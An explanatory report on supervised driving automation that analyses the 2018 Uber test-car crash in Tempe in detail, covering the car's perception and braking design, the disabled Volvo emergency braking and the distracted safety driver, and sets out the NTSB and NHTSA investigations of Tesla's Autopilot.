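# Safety drivers and supervised driving automation: the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the Tesla Autopilot investigations

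## What does a person supervising an automated car have to do?

Some cars can steer and control their own speed but still depend on a person in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when the automation fails. Technology companies use this arrangement to test self-driving prototypes on public streets, and carmakers sell it to the public as driver assistance. People have died in both settings while the supervisor was not watching. On 18 March 2018, a prototype owned by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after the employee in the driver's seat had been looking down towards her phone. Since a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in May 2016, two United States federal agencies have examined hundreds of crashes of Teslas whose drivers were responsible for supervising a system called Autopilot. The agencies are the National Transportation Safety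 Board (NTSB), which studies crashes and recommends changes, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicles.

Uber's test cars were Volvo XC90s that it had fitted with radar, cameras, a laser rangefinder and its own software. On routes Uber had mapped in advance, the software did all the driving, including lane changes, turns and stops at traffic lights, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). An employee sat at the wheel as the safety driver, which Uber called a "vehicle operator". While the software was driving, the safety driver had to watch the road and the system, keep both hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, take control in an emergency, and log unusual events on a dashboard tablet. Uber gave its safety drivers at least three weeks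 of training, some of it on a closed course with motorised pedestrian dummies. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee in the passenger seat did the logging.

A Tesla owner needs only an ordinary licence and learns the job from the manual and the car's screen. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) uses "Autopilot" to mean a combination of cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps the car's distance from the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla applies the name to a wider suite of features, and its manual page *About Autopilot* warns owners that none of them replaces the driver. Tesla's *Limitations and Warnings* says that owners using Autosteer must keep their hands on the wheel at all times and be ready to act immediately. An older Model 3 manual also cautioned that Autosteer will not steer around an object in the lane. Tesla's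 more capable product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), helps take the car to a destination, but Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* still requires a fully attentive driver.

### Two places on the scale, one job

Engineers and regulators sort these systems on a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) divides driving into steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to whatever is on the road. A Level 2 system handles steering and speed together but does only a limited part of the detecting and responding. The driver does the rest and supervises, which NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* summarizes as "You drive, you monitor." The standard reserves the term "automated driving system" (ADS) for Level 3 and above, where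 the system performs the whole driving task, at least within set limits. A Level 3 system may still prompt a person to take over, while a Level 4 system needs no human driver inside its limits.

Autopilot is a Level 2 system. Uber's was an ADS still in development, and the NTSB judged that Uber intended it for Level 4. A Level 4 car needs nobody at the wheel once it is finished, but until then it needs somebody there the whole time, because its developers expect it to make mistakes and are driving it to find them.

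Uber's car was nominally two levels above a Tesla, but the person in the driver's seat had much the same work to do in both. Neither driver could count on a warning. A Level 3 system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after requesting that the driver take over, but the standard does not require this at Level 2. Nor does it class a Level 2 system's momentary lapse as a "system failure" when the lapse results from the limits of the design. Autosteer may therefore be working as designed when it keeps the car heading towards an obstacle in the lane. Uber's software sounded an early alert before the car left the mapped area, but after a sudden fault the alert came only when the system disengaged. If the software misread the scene and detected no danger, it would not sound an alert.

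The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* draws the same parallel. It describes the primary role of a driver using a Level 2 system as that of an "automation (or safety) monitor" and reports the same weakness in safety drivers.

Safety drivers and Tesla owners come to the job differently. After the Tempe crash, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a voluntary guide to choosing and training safety drivers. AVSC (2019) recommends at least three years' driving experience, no serious violations in the previous three years, a drug test, and written and practical exams. It also recommends choosing candidates who like new technology without being naively confident in it, and who expect it to fail. The guide does not cover Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, and nobody screens Tesla buyers in this way. However, Tesla owners supervise a finished product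 rather than a prototype that is expected to go wrong.

### Watch, notice, decide, act

The AVSC divides a safety driver's duties into anticipating a failure and controlling the car if one occurs. More specifically, the supervisor has to watch the road, notice that the system is about to fail, decide to step in, and act.

A car travelling at 45 mph, the highest speed at which Uber tested in Tempe, covers about 20 metres every second. If a truck is stopped in its lane 100 metres ahead, the car will reach it in about five seconds. Tempe police calculated that Uber's Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on the road where the crash happened, and at that rate the car needs about 22 metres to stop. That leaves 78 metres, or a little under four seconds, for the person supervising to see the truck, realise that the car is not slowing, decide to intervene and get a foot onto the brake. During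 a three-second look at a phone, the car covers 60 of those metres. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB estimated that an attentive safety driver would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond.

It is hard for a supervisor to notice that the car is failing to respond, because for the first second or two a car that is going to brake for a truck looks the same from the driver's seat as one that isn't. An ordinary driver knows whether she is about to brake. A supervisor who steps in at once will often interrupt a system that was about to brake anyway, while one who waits to be sure travels another 20 metres every second. Uber leaned towards waiting. The NTSB found that it expected safety drivers to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was truly imminent, and not to respond to false alarms caused by the system's own errors.

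The last step is mechanically simple. Braking, steering or accelerating immediately switched off Uber's system. A takeover is the moment when the human resumes control, whether or not the car has requested it. Takeovers that the car has not requested matter most for safety.

The supervisor also has to know the automation's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, including types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. Uber's domain in Tempe covered mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, but not highways, heavy rain or snow. The software would not engage off the mapped route, but the safety driver had to judge the weather. Tesla specifies controlled-access highways for Autosteer and rules out construction zones and places where cyclists or pedestrians may be present. These limits appear as warnings in the manual, so it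 is up to the owner to observe them.

To check that the person is doing all this, a car can have a driver engagement system, a set of sensors, warnings and lockouts that establish whether the driver is paying attention. Most of these systems have relied on detecting the driver's hands on the steering wheel, a method the NTSB considers inadequate. Autopilot's version became central to the Tesla investigations. Hands on the wheel are evidence only about the last of the four steps, because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone.

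### Automation complacency

Failure to watch and notice is called automation complacency. The NTSB defines it as a decline in performance that results from a human operator's "less-than-adequate monitoring" of an automated system. An older definition, in a NASA report that the board cites, describes it as self-satisfaction based on an unjustified assumption that the system is fine. The NTSB's definition is more useful for investigating crashes, because investigators can measure where a driver was looking but can only guess how satisfied she felt. It is also broader. NTSB investigators count both unintentional mind-wandering and deliberate misuse among the ways complacent drivers disengage, so the term can cover both a driver whose mind wanders while she faces the road and one who starts a film.

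Researchers knew that people can become complacent when monitoring automation well before there were automated cars. The NTSB reviewed evidence from simulated industrial control, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It shows that people tend to be less complacent when the monitoring task is simple, and worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

Improving the automation makes its supervisor worse at catching mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and an alert supervisor misses one mistake in a thousand. The car then crashes once in 100,000 miles. Engineers improve the system so that it makes a dangerous mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the supervisor, who has seen nothing go wrong for weeks, now misses one in ten. The car still crashes once in 100,000 miles. The research does not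 show that the two effects cancel exactly, and a better system may well be safer overall even with a less attentive supervisor. But a developer cannot assume that the supervisor will perform as well once the software improves. The AVSC guide notes that when a test vehicle makes fewer errors, safety drivers must stay vigilant for longer stretches, and it warns that repeated success does not reduce the need for oversight.

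Supervising the car is still the human's job. The levels describe the role that a system's design assigns to the human. In an example from ISO and SAE International, a person who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. It is a separate question how far a designer may rely on people to perform a role they are known to perform badly, and the two federal agencies address it with different powers.

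### Probable cause and safety defects

The NTSB investigates aviation, rail, shipping, pipeline and road accidents. It ends each investigation by stating a "probable cause" and usually makes recommendations. This term is unrelated to the probable cause police need for an arrest, and it assigns no legal fault. Under its own rules, the board does not determine anyone's rights or liabilities, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. The Tempe report is easy to misread as assigning legal blame because it put the safety driver's failure to monitor the road first and listed Uber's inadequate safety practices and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

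The NTSB cannot order anyone to act. It sends recommendations to companies, states and other agencies, and tracks their responses. In its report on a fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, the board recommended that NHTSA evaluate Autopilot for safety defects. NHTSA (2020) replied to the report's recommendations by letter. The board has examined Ford's system as well as Tesla's. *Partial Automation Investigations*, an NTSB list updated in April 2026, covers six crashes between 2016 and 2024, and the two most recent investigations on it are the ones that examined Ford's system.

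NHTSA has legal powers that the board lacks. According to NHTSA's summary, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act authorises the agency to investigate and requires manufacturers to report any safety-related defect that involves an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. Owners then get a free repair or other remedy. The agency's Office of Defects Investigation screens complaints and other data, and if they suggest a pattern, it usually begins with a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA staff send the manufacturer a formal request for information. Depending on the answer, the evaluation leads to a closed case, a recall, or an engineering analysis, which is a much more detailed technical study. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, the agency aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and an engineering analysis within eighteen.

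*NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall* explains that a manufacturer can start a recall itself or NHTSA can order one. In the main Autopilot case, preliminary evaluation PE21020 became engineering analysis EA22002, and after discussions with the agency Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December 2023. According to NHTSA, Tesla concluded in that filing that Autopilot's controls may in certain circumstances be insufficient for a system that requires constant human supervision. A defect can therefore lie in how a car keeps its driver attentive, as well as in its brakes or steering. If the agency doubts that a remedy works, it can open a further investigation, called a recall query, which it aims to complete within eight months.

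## Why did the Uber test car leave emergency braking to its driver?

Uber's engineers did not trust their software to distinguish real emergencies from false ones, so they capped how hard it could brake and relied on the safety driver to brake harder than that. In Tempe, the software took more than four seconds to identify that the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, was crossing into the car's path. By then, stopping in time required harder braking than Uber permitted, and the software waited another second before sounding an alert.

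Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes of North Mill Avenue at a point with no crosswalk. She was moving from the car's left to its right. It was 9:58 p.m., the road was dry and there were streetlights. The car's radar first detected her from about 107 metres away, and the system reported no sensor faults during the trip. NTSB investigators used Uber's data to reconstruct how the software interpreted her from then on.

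| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's prediction or action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the left lane |
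| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Action suppression ends; first alert |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Safety driver takes the wheel |

The car slowed by 5.6 mph in the last two and a half seconds. At least until the alert, it was slowing for a planned right turn at the next junction, not braking for Herzberg.

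### A new object each time

Uber's software combined data from the car's sensors to label each object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" before predicting where it would go. It then usually assigned the object a goal, meaning what an object of that kind typically does. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally be given the goal of continuing along that lane. The software used this goal and the object's tracking history, its earlier recorded positions, to project several possible paths. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal, treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

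Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. Herzberg's label changed several times in four seconds, and each time the software treated her as a new object. Without her earlier positions, it could not detect that she was moving, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was, outside the car's path. If a label lasted until the next reading, the software had a little history to use. But by then it had also assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle, and it predicted that she would travel in the same direction as the car along the next lane, which was also outside the car's path.

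In *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* (2018), Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argues that the labels should not have mattered so much. He thinks software is fairly often unsure what a distant object is, but that Uber's should still have worked out that something was crossing the road and would reach the car's lane as the car arrived.

Even if Uber's software had labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. It could also project a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept labelling her a pedestrian from one reading to the next, and it never gave Herzberg that label. The NTSB attributes the missing label to the missing crosswalk in one passage, but in another it treats the wrong labels and the missing goal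 as separate limitations. The second explanation fits the design better, because the software chose a label from its sensor data before assigning a goal.

Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. It trained its safety drivers to watch for these pedestrians, and drivers told investigators they routinely encountered them while testing. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB accepted that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system, but concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

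The software came closest to avoiding her 1.5 seconds before impact, when it placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her to the right. It had just relabelled her "other", so it treated her as stationary, but she was walking to the right. Three tenths of a second later the plan no longer worked, and the software predicted a collision for the first time.

### Limits on braking

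Uber set two limits on its software's braking. The first was a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s² (0.71 g), which slows a car by about 16 mph every second. This was well below the 0.92 g that the brakes could reach. The second capped jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, at 5 m/s³. Starting from no braking, the software would need 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, but in Tempe it detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

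If preventing a collision would take more than either limit allowed, the software classed the situation as an emergency and began action suppression, withholding braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and calculated another path. The safety driver could use that second to take over, but the car gave her no signal that it had begun. If the software then found that it could avoid the collision within the limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually. It would not apply its full permitted braking to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

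These rules made hard braking unlikely when the obstacle was real. A situation counted as an emergency only if it already required more braking than Uber permitted, and a second later the car would be closer and would usually have to brake even harder. The permitted braking could be enough only if the obstacle had moved or the software had changed its estimate of the danger. The delay helped filter out false alarms, but it mostly used up time when the alarm was genuine.

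In Tempe, the one-second delay ended when the car was about 3.5 metres from Herzberg, and the alert sounded. The safety driver had looked up from her phone less than a second earlier. She took the wheel just before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the car had begun its gradual slowdown before she took over.

The recorded speeds allow an estimate of how much each rule mattered. The estimates here are based on the NTSB's figures but are not the board's findings, and they treat Herzberg as if she were standing at the point of impact. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22.3 metres away. To stop within a distance *d* from a speed *v*, a car needs a constant deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*). The Uber car therefore needed 19.3² ÷ (2 × 22.3), or about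 8.4 m/s², which is 0.85 g. Its brakes could have slowed it at that rate, but Uber's limit on braking did not allow it.

If the software had braked at its permitted 7 m/s² from that instant, the car would have hit Herzberg at a little over 17 mph. The limit on how quickly braking could build up also prevented this. If braking had started from zero and grown by 5 m/s² each second, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph, or nearer 30 mph if the braking had built on the car's gentle deceleration for the turn. The actual speed was 39 mph. If Uber had removed only action suppression, the software would still not have braked hard for a collision it could not avoid. It would only have sounded its alert and begun its gradual slowdown a second earlier. If Uber had also dropped that rule but kept both limits, the impact would have been about 4 to 9 mph slower.

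Dropping only the rule against braking to soften a collision would also have made little difference, because the software would still have gone through its one-second action suppression. The car would then have had 3.5 metres left, and even immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have slowed it only to about 37 mph.

The wrong predictions did more to keep the car from stopping in time than any of the braking rules. At 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software expected Herzberg to travel along the left lane, the car was about 48 metres from where it hit her. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within both of Uber's limits. If the software had predicted her path correctly even then, it could have stopped the car without treating the situation as an emergency.

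### False alarms

Uber told investigators that it introduced action suppression because it was concerned about false alarms, in which the software would detect a hazard where there was none and respond with an extreme manoeuvre. A car that brakes hard for no visible reason can be hit from behind by a driver following too closely to stop.

Production cars make similar mistakes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurers' research group, tested several cars with driver assistance on public roads. According to IIHS's *Reality check* (2018), a Tesla Model 3 slowed unexpectedly 12 times in 180 miles, and seven of those slowdowns coincided with tree shadows on the road. The slowdowns were mild and created no danger, but an IIHS engineer warned that harder braking could be a crash risk in heavy traffic. Uber employees told Business Insider in 2018 that their software sometimes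 mistook the shadows of branches for physical obstacles. An Uber spokesperson denied this and said the cars stopped for actual branches in the road.

Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the one in Tempe. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not attribute these collisions to needless braking, but they make Uber's concern easier to understand.

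Business Insider also saw an internal email from November 2017 in which several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They argued that it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation" because such actions were risky if the safety driver did not take over in time and other motorists were not paying attention. The engineers had therefore considered that a safety driver might react too slowly, but they treated this as a reason to distrust the car's emergency actions. Their change meant that if a hazard was real, the car depended on that same driver to react in time. A few weeks later they restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

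Some employees suspected another motive. Two days before the engineers' email, a member of Uber's product team had sent out a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a planned year-end demonstration. Business Insider reported that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress its new chief executive on a test ride. The evidence is the timing and the accounts of unnamed employees. In the quoted passage from the email, the engineers give a safety reason, and Uber cited false alarms in its explanation to the NTSB. The motives are hard to separate because a car that brakes for fewer imaginary obstacles is both more comfortable and less likely to be hit from behind.

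Templeton thinks it was probably reasonable in itself to leave hard braking to the safety driver, provided that the driver was competent. An attentive person would have noticed Herzberg early, seen that the car was not slowing, and braked sooner and more gently than the software. He also points out that a car could compromise by braking for doubtful obstacles when nobody is close behind it, and only for more certain ones when somebody is.

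He finds it much harder to explain why the car did not alert the driver as soon as it detected a probable obstacle. A false alert does far less harm than false emergency braking. Too many false alerts might teach drivers to ignore the sound, but that is a reason to tune the alert rather than omit it. In this crash, though, an alert at the start of action suppression would have helped very little. The safety driver looked up without one about a second before the impact and needed almost all of that second to start steering. A useful alert would have had to come earlier, when the software was still predicting that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path.

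The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system still in development. It was more critical of combining that delay with a design that did not brake when a collision was unavoidable. The combination made the car more dependent on other safeguards, one of which Uber had switched off.

### Volvo's own brakes

The Volvo XC90 came with an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system, which brakes on its own when a collision is imminent. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists, and it sounded a forward collision warning. Both functions worked when a person was driving and switched off whenever Uber's software took over.

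Early accounts of the crash sometimes confused the decision to disable Volvo's emergency braking with the limits on Uber's own software. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published in May 2018, stated that Uber did not enable emergency braking under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". This referred to braking by Uber's software, but Fortune (2018) gave it as the reason for disabling Volvo's system. The preliminary report also stated that Uber's system was not designed to alert the driver, whereas the final report describes an alert that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

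Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for switching Volvo's system off. Volvo's radar and Uber's radars operated on the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for prioritizing braking commands if both systems sent them. Volvo had given Uber the means to deactivate the Volvo system automatically.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done. It created 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, with different walking speeds and crossing angles, because the video did not show exactly how she had walked. The collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before. Even though Volvo assumed that the driver did nothing, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations by slowing enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than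 10 mph.

Those results depend on Volvo's favourable assumptions that its sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The real system could respond to pedestrians and cyclists only at speeds up to 43 mph, about the speed of Uber's car, and could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. From 43 mph, those maximum reductions leave an impact speed of 13 to 15 mph, so the simulated impacts at under 10 mph look slightly optimistic, unless the car's deceleration for the turn made up the difference.

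Physical tests give the simulation some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In earlier tests by the European New Car Assessment Programme, a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. But good performance in one test does not guarantee it in another. IIHS's *2026 Volvo S90*, which covers S90s built since 2022, reports that the car slowed by only 12 mph before impact in a daytime test at 25 mph with a crossing child.

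Volvo's system would probably have made the crash less severe and might have prevented it. Claims Journal (2018) reported that David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, said Herzberg might have survived if the system had been able to intervene. Volvo's warning might also have helped, since it would have sounded more than two seconds before Uber's alert.

The NTSB found that Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking system without replacing all of its functions. In some respects, Uber's software was worse at avoiding collisions than Volvo's system. For instance, Volvo's system could brake to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

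### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed about nine months later, on 20 December 2018. By then it had solved both of the problems that had kept Volvo's system switched off. It had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, depending on the circumstances, when both commanded the brakes. Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's software was driving.

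Uber also changed how its software predicted movement. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and it could treat a pedestrian as intending to cross the road away from a crosswalk.

Uber shortened the period of action suppression in stages and then removed it, so the software no longer waited in emergencies. Uber also allowed the software to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. It raised the limit on jerk from 5 to 20 m/s³, so braking could reach 7 m/s² in about a third of a second. By the same calculation as before, a car that followed the new rules from 1.2 seconds before impact would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph, instead of 35 mph under the old jerk limit.

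Uber told investigators that removing action suppression had not led to more false alarms or more needless hard braking. However, by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. At that speed a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres, compared with 29 metres at 45 mph. The software can therefore brake later, when an object is much closer and easier to identify. This makes the loop results weak evidence of how often the new software would have braked needlessly at the speeds Uber's cars had driven in Tempe.

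The NTSB asked Uber to assess the changes, so Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. In this simulation, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path, began braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided her. To stop within 88 metres, the car would have needed to brake at less than a quarter of a g, far below the threshold for an emergency.

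Employees told Business Insider that Uber had invested very little in simulation before Herzberg's death. Replaying a crash is a useful check that software no longer makes the same mistake, but it doesn't test how the software would handle a different pedestrian on a different road. Uber also ran this test itself, on a case whose outcome it already knew. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, says the new version contained other changes too, so the simulation cannot isolate the effect of keeping the tracking history or of allowing for pedestrians away from crosswalks. The report adds that Uber had planned some of its technical and operational changes before the crash.

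## Why was the Uber safety driver not watching the road?

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, spent five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down, and she had been looking down on and off for the whole trip. Federal investigators and her lawyers agree that she was looking at a phone, but they disagree about which phone and why. She was alone in the car because Uber had stopped sending a second employee with its safety drivers, and Uber's managers rarely checked the video from the camera filming her. The evidence that she was not watching the road is very strong, but the evidence for the NTSB's explanation, automation complacency, is weaker.

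### Eleven minutes of looking down

The car was moving for 31.5 of the almost 39 minutes it spent on public roads that evening. From the video, NTSB investigators calculated that Vasquez spent 34 percent of the moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds. It came on her first lap of the route, on the stretch of North Mill Avenue where the car hit Elaine Herzberg 23.5 minutes later. At the road's speed limit of 45 mph, a car travels more than 500 metres in 26.5 seconds.

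In the three minutes before the impact, the safety driver looked down 23 times, or about once every eight seconds. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. The final one began six seconds before the impact, and she looked up with about one second left.

Tempe police analyzed the video separately and found that her eyes were off the road for almost seven of the nearly 22 minutes the car was moving, according to Courthouse News. That is about 32 percent, close to the NTSB's figure, although the police counted over a shorter period. They also thought she looked up later than the NTSB had estimated, half a second before the crash. Police wrote in their report, quoted by Quartz, that her face sometimes "appears to react and show a smirk or laugh" as she looks down.

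The police obtained records from the streaming service Hulu showing that the safety driver's account played a television programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The programme started before the car reached a public road and was still playing at the time of the crash.

The NTSB ruled out several other explanations. Vasquez knew the car and the road, had time to sleep for seven hours the night before, and had been driving for only about 45 minutes. Nobody tested her for drugs or alcohol, but a police specialist examined her at the scene and found no grounds for a test.

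### Tablet, television or work messages

Vasquez told NTSB investigators that she had been using the dashboard tablet just before the crash, and that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat. But the tablet's data show that she last used it about 19 minutes before the crash, when the software disengaged and she logged the event. After that it displayed nothing that needed a response. The video also shows her taking a phone out of a backpack before the drive and placing it at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. Investigators found a slot below the tablet that could have held a phone where the driver could easily see it.

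Her lawyers gave a different account four years later, while she faced a charge of negligent homicide. In *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to the county attorney, Kratter and Morrison (2022) wrote that the phone near her right knee was her work phone, which had a black case and no Hulu app. They said her personal phone, in a gold case, was on the passenger seat, and she was only listening to the programme through the car's Bluetooth. According to the letter, Uber allowed this and even encouraged drivers to listen to podcasts, audiobooks or shows to avoid becoming complacent. The lawyers said she was looking down at Slack, a workplace messaging app, because Uber required her to monitor a constant stream of messages from headquarters.

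Some of the evidence fits this account. Hulu's records can show that a programme was playing but not that anyone was watching it, and a person can laugh at something she hears. But according to the letter, both phones were in different places from where Vasquez had told the NTSB they were, and she was looking at a phone instead of the tablet. The account is also hard to reconcile with Uber's written policy, which banned phone use while driving. Kratter and Morrison argued that anyone could tell the two phones apart on the video by their cases. Prosecutors replied that she could present her version at trial, but she later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, so no jury heard it.

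Kratter and Morrison also claimed that a detective's mistakes about the phones had tainted the NTSB's report. If they are right, the board was wrong to name her personal phone as the distraction. But its figures for how long she looked down would still be valid, because its own investigators took them from the video. The lawyers' account would mainly increase Uber's share of the responsibility, because it would mean the company expected a lone safety driver to look away from the road to read messages while the car was moving.

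### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

The road was much better lit than it looks on the dashboard video, in which Herzberg emerges from the dark only about two seconds before the impact. Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). But NTSB investigators who visited at the same time of night could see considerably more than the camera had recorded. Five of the six streetlights near the site were working, including one about 14 metres before the point of impact.

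Four days after the crash, Tempe police ran a test in which an officer in dark clothing stood with a bicycle at several points along Herzberg's likely path while another officer drove the Volvo towards the first at 5 mph. The driver reported seeing the officer from 194 metres away. An ordinary driver would probably have needed to be closer, because the test driver was moving very slowly and knew what to look for. *Death By Uber 1*, a review by the human-factors expert Green, calls the police work on sight distance and reaction time badly flawed.

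Without relying on that test, NTSB investigators calculated from the recorded positions of the car and Herzberg that nothing blocked the driver's view of her from 5.6 seconds before impact, when the two were 107 metres apart. Even so, an attentive driver might not have noticed her at once, because the car was finishing a curve and coming out from under an overpass, and drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond their own lane. The board therefore also considered a later moment, 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was on the straight, 74 metres from the point of impact, and Herzberg had just entered the next lane.

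At 44 mph, the car would have taken 2.1 seconds to stop under maximum braking. The NTSB subtracted this from the time available and concluded that a driver could have stopped before reaching Herzberg by braking within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the software's first detection. Its estimate of two to four seconds comes from these two figures.

The subtraction understates the margin because the time to impact is calculated for a car travelling at nearly full speed, and a braking car covers less ground each second. Subtracting the stopping distance from the distance to Herzberg is more accurate. At 44 mph (19.7 metres per second) and 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²), the car needs 19.7² ÷ (2 × 9.0), or about 21 metres, to stop. When it entered the straight, it could have travelled another 53 metres before braking, which takes 2.7 seconds. From the first detection, the driver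 had about 85 metres, or 4.3 seconds, before having to brake. A driver who braked at the NTSB's deadline would have stopped roughly 15 metres short of Herzberg. In practice, a driver would need some of that extra margin, because brakes take a moment to reach full force and few people brake as hard as the car allows.

It is less certain that an attentive safety driver would have acted within 2.7 seconds. Unlike an ordinary driver, she would first have had to realise that the car was not going to brake by itself. Earlier in the trip, when the software sounded an alert before disengaging, Vasquez took three seconds to take control, although this was a routine handover and she had no reason to hurry.

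The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The Tempe police were more certain, concluding that the crash would not have happened if the driver had not been distracted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). Green argues that the police judged Vasquez by the standard of a conventional driver and ignored evidence that people supervising automation are less vigilant and respond more slowly. This is a good reason to prefer the NTSB's wording. But slow reactions cannot explain why Vasquez did not see Herzberg in time, because Vasquez was not looking at the road until it was too late.

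### One driver instead of two

When Vasquez began training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. She started in the passenger seat as an "event tagger", using a laptop to follow the car's path and record anything unusual. In September and October Uber merged the two jobs, and on 25 October it began training her to work alone. Uber told the NTSB that the new dashboard tablet had made the logging simple enough for one person, and that merging the jobs allowed it to put more cars on the road.

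But the NTSB also considered the tagger an extra pair of eyes and a reminder to the driver of her responsibilities. It seems unlikely that Vasquez would have looked down for 26.5 seconds beside a colleague whose job was to notice what went wrong. Removing the tagger also gave the driver a new reason to look away from the road, since she now had to use the tablet herself. Newsday reported that Albert Morrison, one of Vasquez's lawyers, told the court that putting her in the car without a second employee had made a crash only a matter of time.

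Uber could have made up for some of this by reviewing its video. Managers told investigators that they did spot checks for rule violations. However, the checks were infrequent and usually came after someone reported a possible violation. Uber could not document how often it did them, because it kept records only when it found a violation.

Before the crash, between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 safety drivers who had broken its phone ban. It fired nine and retrained the other nine, even though its rules listed dismissal as the penalty for phone use. More drivers had probably broken the ban, since managers rarely looked at video of drivers nobody had reported.

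Nobody had reported Vasquez, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her video before the crash. She had completed the route in autonomous mode 73 times and had never received a reprimand. Uber rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on her professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

The division developing Uber's cars had more than 1,000 employees, but it had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did the safety manager's job and so had to judge whether their own operations were safe.

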